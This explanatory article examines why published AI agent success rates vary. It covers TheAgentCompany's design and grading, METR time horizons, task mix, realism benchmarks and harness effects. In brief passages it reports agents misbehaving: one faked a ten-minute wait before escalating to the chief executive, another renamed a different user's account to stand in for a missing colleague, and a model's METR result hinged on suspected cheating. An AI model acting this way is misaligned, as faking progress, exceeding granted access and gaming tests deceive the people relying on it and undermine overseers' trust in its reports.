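# AI agent success rates: why published failure figures differ, and how test design and funding shape them

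## What an agent's success rate measures

An AI agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a command line or files. While a chatbot answers a question about a tax form with text, an agent can open the spreadsheet that holds the wages, fill in the form, write to the finance director about the unclear boxes and save the result. Companies sell agents for programming, office work and customer service, and researchers test them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an environment for the agent to work in and a rule for grading what it does. The usual summary is the success rate, which is the share of attempts that the grader counts as passed. An attempt is one run of one agent on one task. The failure rate is the share of attempts that don't pass.

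Published failure rates for AI agents range from a few per cent to nearly 100 per cent. One of the most widely repeated, about 70 per cent, comes from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built with colleagues elsewhere. In 2025 news outlets reported it as the share of office tasks that AI agents get wrong. The figure is genuine, but understanding what it measures requires examining each part of the test, and most agent tests have the same parts.

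### The simulated company

The benchmark *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) simulates a small software firm that makes databases, a web crawler and AI tools. The firm's internal network consists of four open-source programs: GitLab for code and technical documents, ownCloud for shared files, Plane for task lists, and RocketChat for messages between staff. The researchers filled these programs with data from real software projects and material they wrote themselves. The agent also gets its own sealed-off Linux machine, which stands in for a work laptop.

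The environment is the computer, files, websites and simulated people that an agent works with during a test. The researchers can reset it to the same starting state before each attempt. Graham Neubig, who directed the project, explained why it used a fake company in a university news release, reproduced in Warehouse Automation's *Worst Employees You’ll Never Hire*. Putting an agent inside a real company would be difficult, and other laboratories could not repeat the test. In a fake one, Neubig said, "we could run the same experiments over and over and over".

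The firm has seventeen simulated employees, including a chief technology officer, a finance director and a human resources manager. The AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024, plays each of them from a short profile of the person's role, duties and projects, and the agent talks to them over RocketChat. Xu and colleagues tested one agent at a time and used the same model for the employees with every agent, because the employees are part of the test environment.

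To create the 175 tasks, the researchers started with O*NET, a US Department of Labor database of occupations and their tasks. They looked for occupations with many workers and high pay, excluded those that need physical labour, and chose a software company as the setting because it could employ people in several of the remaining occupations. They then wrote tasks based on the O*NET lists, their own work experience and brainstorming with language models, favouring concrete tasks with clear criteria for success. This took 20 people more than two months and about 3,000 hours. Of the finished tasks, 69 are in software development. The other 106, about 60% of the total, comprise 29 in human resources, 28 in project management, 15 in administration, 14 in data science, 12 in finance and 8 in other areas.

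A language model on its own only produces text. Other software, the harness, turns that text into commands and clicks, sends back the results, and decides when the work is over. Many researchers call it a scaffold. Xu and colleagues used OpenHands, an open-source harness, for all but one of their set-ups. It gives the model a command line, a Python session and a web browser. At each step, the harness sends the model the task history and the latest observation, such as the output of a command, then carries out the action the model chooses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when it was the model being tested, took about 29 steps per task at an average cost of $6.34.

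In the study's best-known anecdote, an agent could not get past a pop-up window on a website, which Neubig called a silly little thing that would not bother a human. The failure reflected, at least in part, the harness (the software around the model) rather than the model's intelligence. Yufan Song, one of the study's lead researchers, explained in PYMNTS's *Are AI Agents Ready to Take Over Human Work?* that the harness translated the web page into text before the model received it. The website's designer had not provided for the pop-up in that translation, so the agent could not see it. An agent that could view the page as an image had no trouble with the same task.

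### One task from instruction to grade

One project management task concerns RisingWave, a database that the imaginary firm develops. The agent must use Plane to find the unfinished jobs in the current sprint, a short work period with a fixed list of jobs, then move them to the next sprint and notify the people responsible. It must then download the project's code, run a script that calculates how much of the code the automated tests run, put a summary report on ownCloud, and revise the report after feedback from a simulated project manager.

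A grader is the program, AI model or person that decides whether an attempt passed. In TheAgentCompany, the grader works through a list of checkpoints, each worth points that the task's designers set according to its importance. Xu and colleagues describe the following attempt at the RisingWave task.

| Checkpoint | Points available | Points earned |
|---|---|---|
| Move unfinished jobs to the next sprint | 2 | 2 |
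| Notify the people responsible | 1 | 1 |
| Download the code and run the coverage script | 2 | 1 |
| Write and share the report | 2 | 0 |
| Revise the report after feedback | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 8 | 4 |

The agent downloaded the code but failed to run the script, and never got as far as the report. Two different marks come out of this. One is the full completion score, which is 1 if the agent passes every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. Here it is 0. The other is a partial score, with this formula:

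partial score = 0.5 × (points earned ÷ points available) + 0.5 × (full completion score)

For the RisingWave attempt, that gives 0.5 × 4/8 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.25, or 25 per cent, although the agent earned half the points. Seven of the eight points would have given about 44 per cent, and all eight would have given 100. Xu and colleagues designed this jump to reward finishing. The success rate reported in headlines uses only the full completion score, so the RisingWave attempt counts the same as one in which the agent did nothing.

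Most of the checkpoints are short Python programs that inspect the results of the agent's work or the log of its actions, for example to test whether a file exists or a server responds. Some requirements, such as the clarity of a report, are hard to check this way, and in 51 of the 175 tasks an AI model helps with the grading. That model is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also played the simulated colleagues and was one of the models tested, so there is reason for some caution about its own result. Xu and colleagues respond that the grading model mostly does simple extraction and classification, often only after a keyword search has found nothing, and that three to five contributors reviewed and tested the graders. They also checked the 41 tasks with simulated colleagues in an early version of the benchmark and found that an ambiguous role description had spoiled one attempt.

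### The results, from 2024 onwards

The first version of the study, from December 2024, covered ten models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fully completed the most tasks, 24.0 per cent, followed by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash with 11.4 per cent. A revised version, which the blog post *llms fail at 70 of simple office tasks* cites with the date 19 May 2025, added newer models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first with 30.3 per cent. Some accounts of the study therefore give 24 per cent and others 30. The abstract of *TheAgentCompany* published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has the later figure in a sentence that is otherwise almost unchanged.

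The table shows eight of the thirteen set-ups that Xu and colleagues eventually tested. The last column gives the share of points earned, averaged over all tasks. By their formula, this equals twice the partial score minus the success rate.

| Model | Harness | Tasks fully completed (of 175) | Success rate | Partial score | Share of points earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | OpenHands 0.28.1 | 53 | 30.3% | 39.3% | 48% |
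| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | OpenHands 0.28.1 | 46 | 26.3% | 36.4% | 47% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | OpenHands 0.14.2 | 42 | 24.0% | 34.4% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | OpenHands 0.14.2 | 20 | 11.4% | 19.0% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | OpenHands 0.14.2 | 15 | 8.6% | 16.7% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | OpenHands 0.14.2 | 13 | 7.4% | 14.1% | 21% |
| GPT-4o with o3-mini | OWL RolePlay | 7 | 4.0% | 11.0% | 18% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | OpenHands 0.14.2 | 3 | 1.7% | 5.7% | 10% |

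This table can't be read simply as a ranking of models, because the harness also varies. The newer models ran in a newer version of OpenHands, so the rise from 24.0 to 30.3 per cent reflects both changes, and the table doesn't separate their effects. GPT-4o completed 15 tasks in OpenHands but 7 in OWL RolePlay, a harness in which several agents divide the work, even though a second OpenAI model, o3-mini, helped it there.

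In June 2025 another group, which shared two members with the first, including Neubig, tested a newer model. Soni, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Coding Agents with Multimodal Browsing are Generalist Problem Solvers*, modified OpenHands so that the model received labelled screenshots of web pages as well as text, could search the web directly, and could read PDFs and presentations. Using Claude Sonnet 4, this agent fully completed 33.1 per cent of the tasks with one attempt at each, 6.9 percentage points more than the best agent they compared it with. Again, both the model and the harness had changed. In October 2025 *TheMCPCompany* (2025) based a different benchmark on the simulated company, with a much larger set of tools, so its results do not continue the series.

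All these models are now old, but simulated companies remain a popular test. In *ORGWorld* (Wong, December 2026), an agent must complete every required duty in a nine-hour working day with 15 simulated colleagues, without taking any forbidden action. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 managed this on 69.6 per cent of 56 such days and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on 55.4 per cent, while 13 of the 18 models scored below 20 per cent. The tasks differ from those of TheAgentCompany, so comparing the two sets of figures does not give a rate of progress. However, the newer results show that the 30 per cent from 2025 should not be quoted as the level of present-day agents.

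### How 30.3 per cent became "wrong 70 per cent of the time"

The headline correctly subtracts 30.3 from 100 to get 69.7, but this is the percentage of tasks that the agent did not fully complete, which is different from the percentage it got "wrong". Gemini 2.5 Pro left 122 tasks incomplete, and it still earned about a quarter of the available points on them on average, calculated from the table. The RisingWave agent had moved the right jobs and told the right people before it got stuck, and most office workers would call that unfinished rather than wrong.

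Some failures are more serious than unfinished work. In one task, the agent had to message a colleague and take the matter to the chief executive if ten minutes passed without a reply. Boxuan Li, another of the lead researchers, told PYMNTS that the agent was able to wait, but it simulated the ten minutes and went straight to the chief executive. Another agent could not find the person it needed on RocketChat, so it changed a different user's name to that person's. Under all-or-nothing grading, a single failure rate counts this conduct the same as a report that lacks its last revision.

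The headline's 70 per cent failure rate for "AI agents" was the rate for the best agent in the study. The weakest, which used Alibaba's Qwen2 72B as its model, failed 98.9 per cent of the time on the same tasks, so no single rate applied to AI agents as a class. Anyone using GPT-4o through OpenHands in 2025 would have seen a failure rate well above 70 per cent.

Press accounts sometimes gave the partial scores, but not always accurately. In *The Percentage of Tasks AI Agents Are Currently Failing At*, published on the technology site Futurism, Wilkins wrote that credit for partly completed tasks only brought Gemini's failure rate down to 61.7 per cent. Subtracting the partial score from 100 actually gives 60.7. More important, the result is not a failure rate in any ordinary sense, because every unfinished task loses half its marks under the formula. Counted by points alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro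 missed about 52 per cent. The same attempts by the same agent can therefore produce a failure figure of 70, 61 or 52 per cent. Wilkins named the models but did not mention the harness.

Press coverage also confused the dates of the results. Wilkins placed the study in May 2025, which is right for the revision and the Gemini result, but the GPT-4o, Llama and Amazon figures in the same article had already appeared in the December 2024 version. In January 2026, TechCentral.ie's *AI fails as autonomous employee in simulated company experiment* (2026) presented the original 24 per cent as the state of current AI, about eight months after the researchers had published 30.3 per cent. It added that no other agent passed 10 per cent, though Gemini 2.0 Flash had reached 11.4.

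Other retellings misdescribed the experiment itself. Most of the tasks lie outside software development, and they typically take dozens of steps. Programs grade the work, with some help from an AI model. Audience Intelligence instead describes single-step programming tasks from real repositories, judged by human engineers. Another Futurism article said the researchers had staffed a company entirely with AI agents, but the test put one agent at a time among colleagues whose only job was to answer it. Swaney (2025), in *Researchers Give Artificial Intelligence Failing Grade in use by Employees*, called the study a collaboration with the software company Salesforce, which had actually run a separate test. The confusion can be traced to reports such as Mezha's *AI agents fail 70% of office tasks*, which covered the two tests together and merged their results into one range of 30 to 35 per cent.

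The benchmark has no human success rate to compare with the agents' scores, although the press coverage invited that comparison. People completed all the tasks during the benchmark's construction to check that they were feasible, but Xu and colleagues did not record how often a person succeeds at the first try or how long it takes. A single task can take someone from ten minutes to several hours, and recruiting enough people with the right backgrounds would have cost too much. Neubig said in the news release that "we tried to create the tasks so no one could do them all". An ordinary employee given the whole test, which ranges from tax credits to compiling a graph database, would presumably fail a good part of it too, though nobody knows how much. Xu and colleagues warned against concluding from their results that any particular job is about to disappear.

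### The choices behind a rate

In a result from May 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro satisfied every checkpoint on 53 of 175 tasks in a simulated software company. It worked through OpenHands 0.28.1, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet played the company's staff. Programs, and in some cases Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judged its work. The success rate also depends on how many attempts the agent gets. Every success rate in the study is a whole number of tasks out of 175, which is what one attempt per task would give. Counting the best of several attempts at each task would have left the figure the same or raised it.

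Some benchmark publishers have begun to account for this in their reporting. Exgentic's *Open Agent Leaderboard* scores complete agents, including the model, tools, planning and error recovery, arguing that the same model can perform very differently depending on the rest of the system. Tests vary at least as much as agents do. In November 2026, a few weeks before ORGWorld, a team under Xinping Lei published SWE-CoWork, which also places agents in a simulated software company. According to Faisal (2026), in *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%*, it consists of 101 programming assignments, each with 26 simulated colleagues who hold scattered and sometimes conflicting requirements. The two best models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, passed about 63 per cent of the tests that check whether a code change works, but fully completed fewer than 8 per cent of the assignments.

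Two benchmarks reported within a month of each other both simulate companies and require full completion, yet the best agent scored under 8 per cent on one and nearly 70 per cent on the other. Different models led the two tests, which may account for some of the gap. The tasks, simulated colleagues and requirements also differ, and the two figures alone cannot show how much each difference contributes. A published success rate depends on the task set, the model, the harness, the environment, the grader and its standard of success, and the number of attempts. Changing any of the others can change the rate even if the model stays the same.

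## Which tasks are in the test

A benchmark's tasks are a sample. Its designers choose a few dozen or a few hundred, and readers apply the score to a much larger body of work. Pollsters also question a thousand people to learn about a whole country, but they draw them at random from a list of the population, or something close to one. No such list exists for office tasks. TheAgentCompany started from the O*NET database, which covers the kinds of task in each occupation but not the individual jobs people are given in a particular week. Its tasks are therefore a sample of the clearly checkable computer work that its designers could imagine in a small software firm, which is narrower than office work as a whole.

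Task sets differ in length (how long the work would take a person), subject matter (such as bookkeeping or programming) and realism (how closely the request and its surroundings match what an agent would meet in use). Each can change while the others stay the same. For example, filling in a tax form may take as long on a mock website as on the tax office's own site, but only the real site is likely to interrupt with a security check.

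### Length and the time horizon

The usual yardstick for length is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which an agent succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the nonprofit, which evaluates AI systems, arrives at one. METR first pays professionals to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. The geometric mean of their successful times becomes the length of the task. Where there are no reliable human times, METR uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, which gives the agent's chance of success at any length:

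p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log2 h − log2 t)))

In this formula, p is the chance of success, t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the agent's horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Because the logarithms are to base 2, the inner bracket is the number of doublings between t and h. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half.

Take an invented agent with a horizon of 120 minutes and a slope b of 0.6.

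| Human time for the task | Distance from the horizon | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 3 doublings shorter | 86% |
| 30 minutes | 2 doublings shorter | 77% |
| 1 hour | 1 doubling shorter | 65% |
| 4 hours | 1 doubling longer | 35% |
| 8 hours | 2 doublings longer | 23% |
| 16 hours | 3 doublings longer | 14% |

This agent's average success rate would be about 76 per cent on a benchmark made of the three short tasks and about 24 per cent on one made of the three long tasks. Two publishers using these benchmarks would therefore correctly report failure rates of about 24 and 76 per cent for the same agent.

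The mix of lengths also affects how fast agents appear to improve. If the invented agent's horizon doubles twice, to eight hours, its score rises from 76 to 91 per cent on the short tasks and from 24 to 50 per cent on the long ones. Someone who followed only the short benchmark would see an agent approaching its ceiling and miss that its score on the long tasks had doubled.

A horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can keep working. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An agent's chance of success can also vary widely between tasks of the same length, rather than being about 50% on every task at its horizon. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025 with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it passed about a third every time, failed about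 a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. Two benchmarks made up entirely of two-hour tasks could therefore give GPT-5 very different scores.

Real horizons have grown well past the one in the example. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) recounts that Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon early in 2026, at about five hours, and that its successor, Opus 4.6, soon reached about twelve. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, puts recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a human working week, with the horizon doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That is clearly faster than the pace from 2019 through 2025, which Cotra, who works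 at METR, puts at a little less than two doublings a year. Some coverage still presents it as the old trend continuing. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months as the doubling time in the original chart.

The estimates are also weakest at the long end of the scale. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explains that the benchmark had far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and the human times for the long ones were more often guesses. In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. The November update added much longer tasks, but many of their human times are again estimates, because few people will spend weeks on a test exercise.

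Because so few tasks are informative, small decisions in the analysis can greatly affect the results. When METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting mistake in March, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20 per cent, while those of older models changed less. How METR treated suspected cheating had a much larger effect on the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), the model's horizon was 11.3 hours if attempts with suspected cheating counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes.

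The human times are uncertain even for shorter tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), a writer on the LessWrong forum, points out in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that METR averages the successful human attempts and treats the result as exact. Including the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time shifted by less than 10 per cent in every variant, so the rate of growth is more certain than any single horizon. METR's professionals also start each task without knowing the project, as a new employee or a freelancer would. Someone who already knew it would often be quicker, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't correspond to eight hours of an experienced employee's work.

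The logistic formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rose steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. In the invented example, the 15-minute and 30-minute tasks would be about equally hard, whereas the formula puts them nine points apart.

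Time horizons also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 per cent and those of two versions of the much older GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent. METR wrote that the revision had made clear how important it was to define which distribution of tasks it wanted to measure. A time horizon largely removes the effect of a benchmark's mix of task lengths, as intended, but the result still depends on the kinds of task in the benchmark.

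### Subject matter

METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In other fields, METR found similar growth in time horizons from very different starting points, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. The November update included some tasks that relied more on judgment than on coding. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A model that can finish a week of programming may therefore fail at a different kind of task that a colleague would do in an afternoon.

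*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) examines how far benchmarks as a group lean towards programming. The researchers, at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, include Neubig, who also worked on TheAgentCompany. They gathered 43 agent benchmarks with 72,342 tasks and used OpenAI's GPT-5 to match tasks to O*NET's catalogue of 1,016 occupations, which fall into 23 job families. GPT-5 compared each task's instruction with the catalogue and listed every entry that applied. For the larger benchmarks, the researchers fed in small batches and stopped once new batches added little, so GPT-5 processed 10,288 tasks, about one in seven. In a check on 90 examples, two people and the model agreed about 90 per cent of the time.

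The benchmarks were overwhelmingly about computing, although the "computer and mathematical" job family, which includes programmers, accounts for 7.6 per cent of US employment. Management work is 88 per cent digital but received 1.4 per cent of the benchmark examples. Legal work is 70 per cent digital and received 0.3 per cent, while architecture and engineering work is 71 per cent digital and received 0.7 per cent. Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to convenience, saying that designers favour work they can describe in a short instruction and check automatically.

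The size of the mismatch is uncertain. The 7.6 per cent is computing's share of all employment, including cooks and lorry drivers, and its share of office work alone would be higher. The researchers capped most large benchmarks at about 300 tasks, so WebShop, a shopping benchmark with 12,251 tasks, counts no more than one with 300. They also used a language model to decide which work counts as digital. Other choices would change the percentages, but probably not by enough to make 1.4 per cent a fair share for management.

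TheAgentCompany covers more job families than most of the benchmarks. Its tasks touch seven of the 23 families (30.4 per cent), whereas SWE-bench, a widely used programming benchmark, touches three (13.0 per cent). GDPval, a set of 220 tasks, has the broadest coverage of the 43 benchmarks, at eleven families. But a benchmark can touch a family with one task, so broad coverage doesn't mean the tasks are spread proportionately. About two-fifths of TheAgentCompany's tasks are software development.

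Wang and colleagues concede one argument for the emphasis on programming: software can do work in many other fields, so an agent that programs well may also be useful in finance or law. A benchmark that consists only of programming tasks can't measure whether the skill carries over.

A lopsided selection of tasks can distort overall scores if agents do better in some subjects than others, as the results in *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggest they do. This benchmark consists of 153 everyday errands on live websites. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first with 33.3 per cent overall, and GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu, came third with 24.2. On the work-related errands, such as job applications, Sonnet 4.6 passed 19.0 per cent and GLM-5 passed 38.1. On the travel errands, Sonnet 4.6 passed 23.1 per cent and GLM-5 passed none. Chance could account for part of these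 differences, since the percentages imply only 21 work tasks and 13 travel tasks. Still, a benchmark with only the work tasks would have put GLM-5 well ahead of Sonnet 4.6.

A task's subject explains only part of the variation in scores, though. 机器之心's *AI Agent为什么总是不稳定？* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, describes LiveClawBench, a set of 134 assistant tasks that Samsung built with several universities. Among the strongest models, a task's field accounted for about 9.6 per cent of the variation in scores from task to task, while a profile of what made the task complicated accounted for about 18.6 per cent. The profile records, for example, whether the agent must work across several services or infer a goal that the user left unsaid. Two email tasks can therefore differ more in difficulty than an average email task and an average programming task, and a benchmark with the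 right proportions of subjects could still be full of unusually simple or complicated cases.

### Realism

Three benchmarks from 2026, RealClawBench, ClawsBench and ClawBench, can be used to study realism while holding the model and the harness fixed. Their names are similar because all three use OpenClaw, a popular open-source harness. They differ in which parts of the test come from the real world.

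*RealClawBench* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes its tasks from real requests, logged at an organisation whose employees used OpenClaw in their ordinary work. The logs covered 110,170 sessions, and the agent used tools in 76,155 of them. The researchers removed noise and duplicates, then kept only requests they could reconstruct safely and score with a program. For each task they rebuilt the files and folders the employee had been working with, removed private details, and rewrote the request so that it made sense on its own. They ended up with 281 tasks. The best of 14 models, Claude Opus 4.7, averaged 65.8 per cent over three runs.

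Of the three, this comes closest to drawing a sample from a list. Lv and colleagues also checked whether filtering had distorted the sample. They compared the final tasks with the 76,155 sessions by type of task, number of user messages, number of tools available and number of tool calls, and found similar distributions on all four. None of these measures difficulty, which the filters may well have affected. The researchers dropped every task that called for taste or judgment, and tasks that depended on private services or a graphical interface were more likely to drop out during filtering. Rewriting the tasks also helps the agent, because it no longer has to work out which file "the one from before" refers to. The tasks also come only from what one organisation's staff chose to ask an agent to do, and people who use a tool every day learn which requests are worth making.

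Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) invented both the requests in *CLAWSBENCH* and the environment the agent works in. They built working imitations of Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Docs, Google Drive and Slack, and compared them with recorded responses from real accounts. In one task the agent has to read an on-call rota, look for clashes with people's holidays, read a discussion about swaps, and post a new rota. The benchmark has 44 tasks, of which 24 test whether agents do something harmful. The success rate is the share of attempts at the other 20 that score at least 0.8 out of 1. When agents had full instructions on how to use the services, success rates ranged from 39 to 64 per cent across models and harnesses.

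In ClawBench, agents use a browser to run errands on live websites, such as placing an order, booking an appointment or applying for a job. Participants proposed the errands for sites they regularly use. Software intercepts the last request, such as the one that would place an order, before it reaches the company's server. Zhang and colleagues left out errands that need a phone code, an identity document or a payment that they couldn't safely intercept. Even so, every model failed the same 68 of the 153 tasks.

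The table gives the results in OpenClaw.

| | RealClawBench | ClawsBench | ClawBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks behind the success rate | 281 | 20 | 153 |
| Requests | Real, rewritten | Invented | Proposed by users of the sites |
| Surroundings | Rebuilt files and folders | Imitated office services | 144 live websites |
| How the agent acts | Files and command line | Command line | Web browser |
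| Grader | Program | Program | AI model |
| Attempts per task | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Best model | 65.8% | 63% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.3% | 56% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Not tested | 53% | 6.5% |

The comparison doesn't show that realism halves the score, even though the live websites give the lowest figures. Sonnet 4.6 did about equally well on real requests in rebuilt folders and on invented requests in imitated services, so whether a request was real made no visible difference. ClawBench also differs from the other two in subject, browser use and grader. The grader explains little of the gap, since people who reviewed the same attempts passed 34.6 per cent of Sonnet 4.6's and 8.5 per cent of GPT-5.4's.

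Another part of the gap comes from the websites' defences and how models react to them. Many sites try to keep automated visitors out, and Zhang and colleagues count an attempt as failed if a site's defences stop it. They also start each attempt with a blank browser profile, which probably looks more suspicious to a website than a regular customer's logged-in browser. Models reacted differently to these obstacles. GPT-5.4 ended 85 of its 153 attempts itself and made only 13 tool calls per task on average, fewer than any capable model needed. Its drop from 53 to 6.5 per cent therefore reflects giving up early at least as much as not knowing how to fill in a form. The distinction hardly matters to someone who wants a table booked, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to infer how GPT-5.4 would do in an office with its own internal systems.

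Even tests that share a harness can differ in the instructions they give the agent. In ClawsBench, success rates in OpenClaw were between 39 and 63 per cent when Li and colleagues supplied files explaining the services and a prompt with general rules. Without either, all six models scored between 0 and 8 per cent, and many attempts ended within three steps. The researchers had refined these aids on the same tasks, so they regard the improvement as an upper limit. Results can also differ between harnesses. For a later version of ClawBench with 130 tasks, the ClawBench leaderboard lists GLM-5.1 with 24 passes in the Hermes harness and none in OpenClaw. Employers would normally give an agent some instructions about their systems, but it is debatable whether a test is more realistic with such instructions or without them.

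Ranking tests on a single scale of realism therefore works poorly. RealClawBench uses real requests and ClawBench uses real websites, but neither uses both. A test can also be realistic in ways that have little to do with the reader's question, such as using live websites when the reader wants to know about bookkeeping.

### From one test to all office work

The headline about TheAgentCompany moved from a 70 per cent failure rate on a test to a 70 per cent failure rate on office tasks. Written out in full, the inference needs several premises:

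1. The agent fails 70 per cent of the tasks in the test.
2. Those tasks are a representative sample of office tasks.
3. A share of tasks is the same as a share of work.
4. In an office, the agent would do the tasks under the same conditions as in the test.
5. Whatever the test counts as a failure, an office would count as a failure.
6. Therefore, the agent fails 70 per cent of office work.

The starting figure is sound for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, as long as "fails" means that the agent did not complete every checkpoint.

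The argument is weakest on whether the tasks represent office work. Nobody drew them at random from it, and some of the known differences make the test easier while others make it harder. The preference for concrete, checkable tasks should make it easier than real office work. METR reports that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and calls its own set much "cleaner" than real paid work. The large share of software development probably helps the agents too, since developers have trained models intensively on code. Other choices make the test harder. The team meant the full set to be beyond any one person, and some benchmark designers go further and keep tasks because models fail them. The mix of task lengths may or may not resemble an office worker's week. Without a measure of each effect, one can't say whether the true figure for office work in 2025 was above or below 70 per cent.

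The share of tasks an agent completes can differ from the share of work it completes, because some tasks take longer than others. Suppose an office's only tasks are the six in the table above. The invented agent completes half of them on average, but mostly the short ones. All six would take a person 29 hours and 45 minutes, and the tasks the agent completes account for about 23 per cent of that time on average. Both figures are correct, but a manager deciding how many people to hire needs the second. Weighting the tasks by pay or by the cost of a mistake would give different figures again.

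Office work can be both harder and easier for an agent than a test. A test usually gives the agent one self-contained instruction and a clean starting point, whereas real requests depend on earlier conversations and unwritten habits. But people at work can also answer the agent's questions, correct it halfway and give it better instructions next time. Li and colleagues list the absence of such feedback among the limits of ClawsBench. Their results were at most 8 per cent without the explanatory files and up to 63 per cent with them. Both could describe an agent in its first month at a company, before and after somebody has set it up properly.

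An employer may judge work by a different standard from the test's. It may have some use for unfinished work that the test fails, and it might well object to work that passes every check but annoys a client.

Someone who knows the mix of work they care about can make a more careful inference. Lv and colleagues define a weighted score for this purpose, multiplying the pass rate in each category of task by that category's share of real use and adding up the results. Suppose an agent passes 60 per cent of programming tasks and 20 per cent of administrative ones. On a benchmark with 70 per cent programming and 30 per cent administrative tasks, it scores 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 20 = 48 per cent. For a firm whose work is 10 per cent programming and 90 per cent administration, the same pass rates give 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 20 = 24 per cent, so the failure rate rises from 52 to 76 per cent.

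The method assumes that the benchmark's administrative tasks are about as hard as the firm's own. The firm can check this by running the agent on a few dozen of its past jobs. The method also requires a pass rate for every category, and a law firm would find almost no data on legal work, which makes up 0.3 per cent of the benchmark's examples.

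## The software and machines around the model

Two tests with identical tasks can still differ in the harness, the computer the agent works on, and the limits on its time and money. Several recent studies changed only one of these and kept the model and the tasks fixed. Their results show how much of a failure rate can come from outside the model.

### What a harness does during an attempt

A language model remembers nothing from one call to the next, so the harness has to supply everything the model needs each time. A typical attempt repeats these steps:

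1. The harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, the task, descriptions of the tools, and the history of the attempt so far.
2. The model replies, usually with a request to use a tool, for example to run a command.
3. The harness interprets the request, checks that its rules allow it, and carries it out.
4. It converts the result, such as a web page or an error message, into something the model can read.
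5. It adds the result to the history, and may shorten the history if it has grown too long.
6. It starts the next round, retries a failed step, or ends the attempt and hands the work to the grader.

In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divide the harness into six similar functions. They also distinguish whether the agent solved the task from whether the attempt ended normally with something the grader could read. A success rate combines the two, but an attempt can end normally with a wrong answer, or crash after the agent has done the work.

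A fault at any of these steps can turn a pass into a fail. In the first step, the harness's instructions may contradict the test's. In AssistantBench, a benchmark of slow web searches, agents are supposed to return a blank answer if they can't find the information. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran it for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* in a harness whose instructions were to give an answer anyway and set a separate field to "false". Some models put their explanation for not answering in the answer field, which lowered their scores. The fault with the pop-up window in TheAgentCompany was in the fourth step, where the harness left the window out of the text it gave the model.

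Most set-ups also limit the length of a single reply. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran the Chinese model Qwen3.8-27B on 445 programming tasks in three harnesses. In Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, the limit cut off replies in 52 attempts, and the harness prompted the model to continue. OpenCode, an open-source harness, doesn't do this, and 34 attempts there ended on a cut-off reply. All but one of them failed. The model passed 70.1 per cent of the tasks in OpenCode, 78.2 per cent in Claude Code and 79.3 per cent in the third harness, mini-SWE-agent. When Liu and Han raised the limit on the tasks where replies had been cut off, OpenCode's passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146. The rise is consistent with cut-off replies having lowered OpenCode's score, but it could also be due to chance (p = 0.076).

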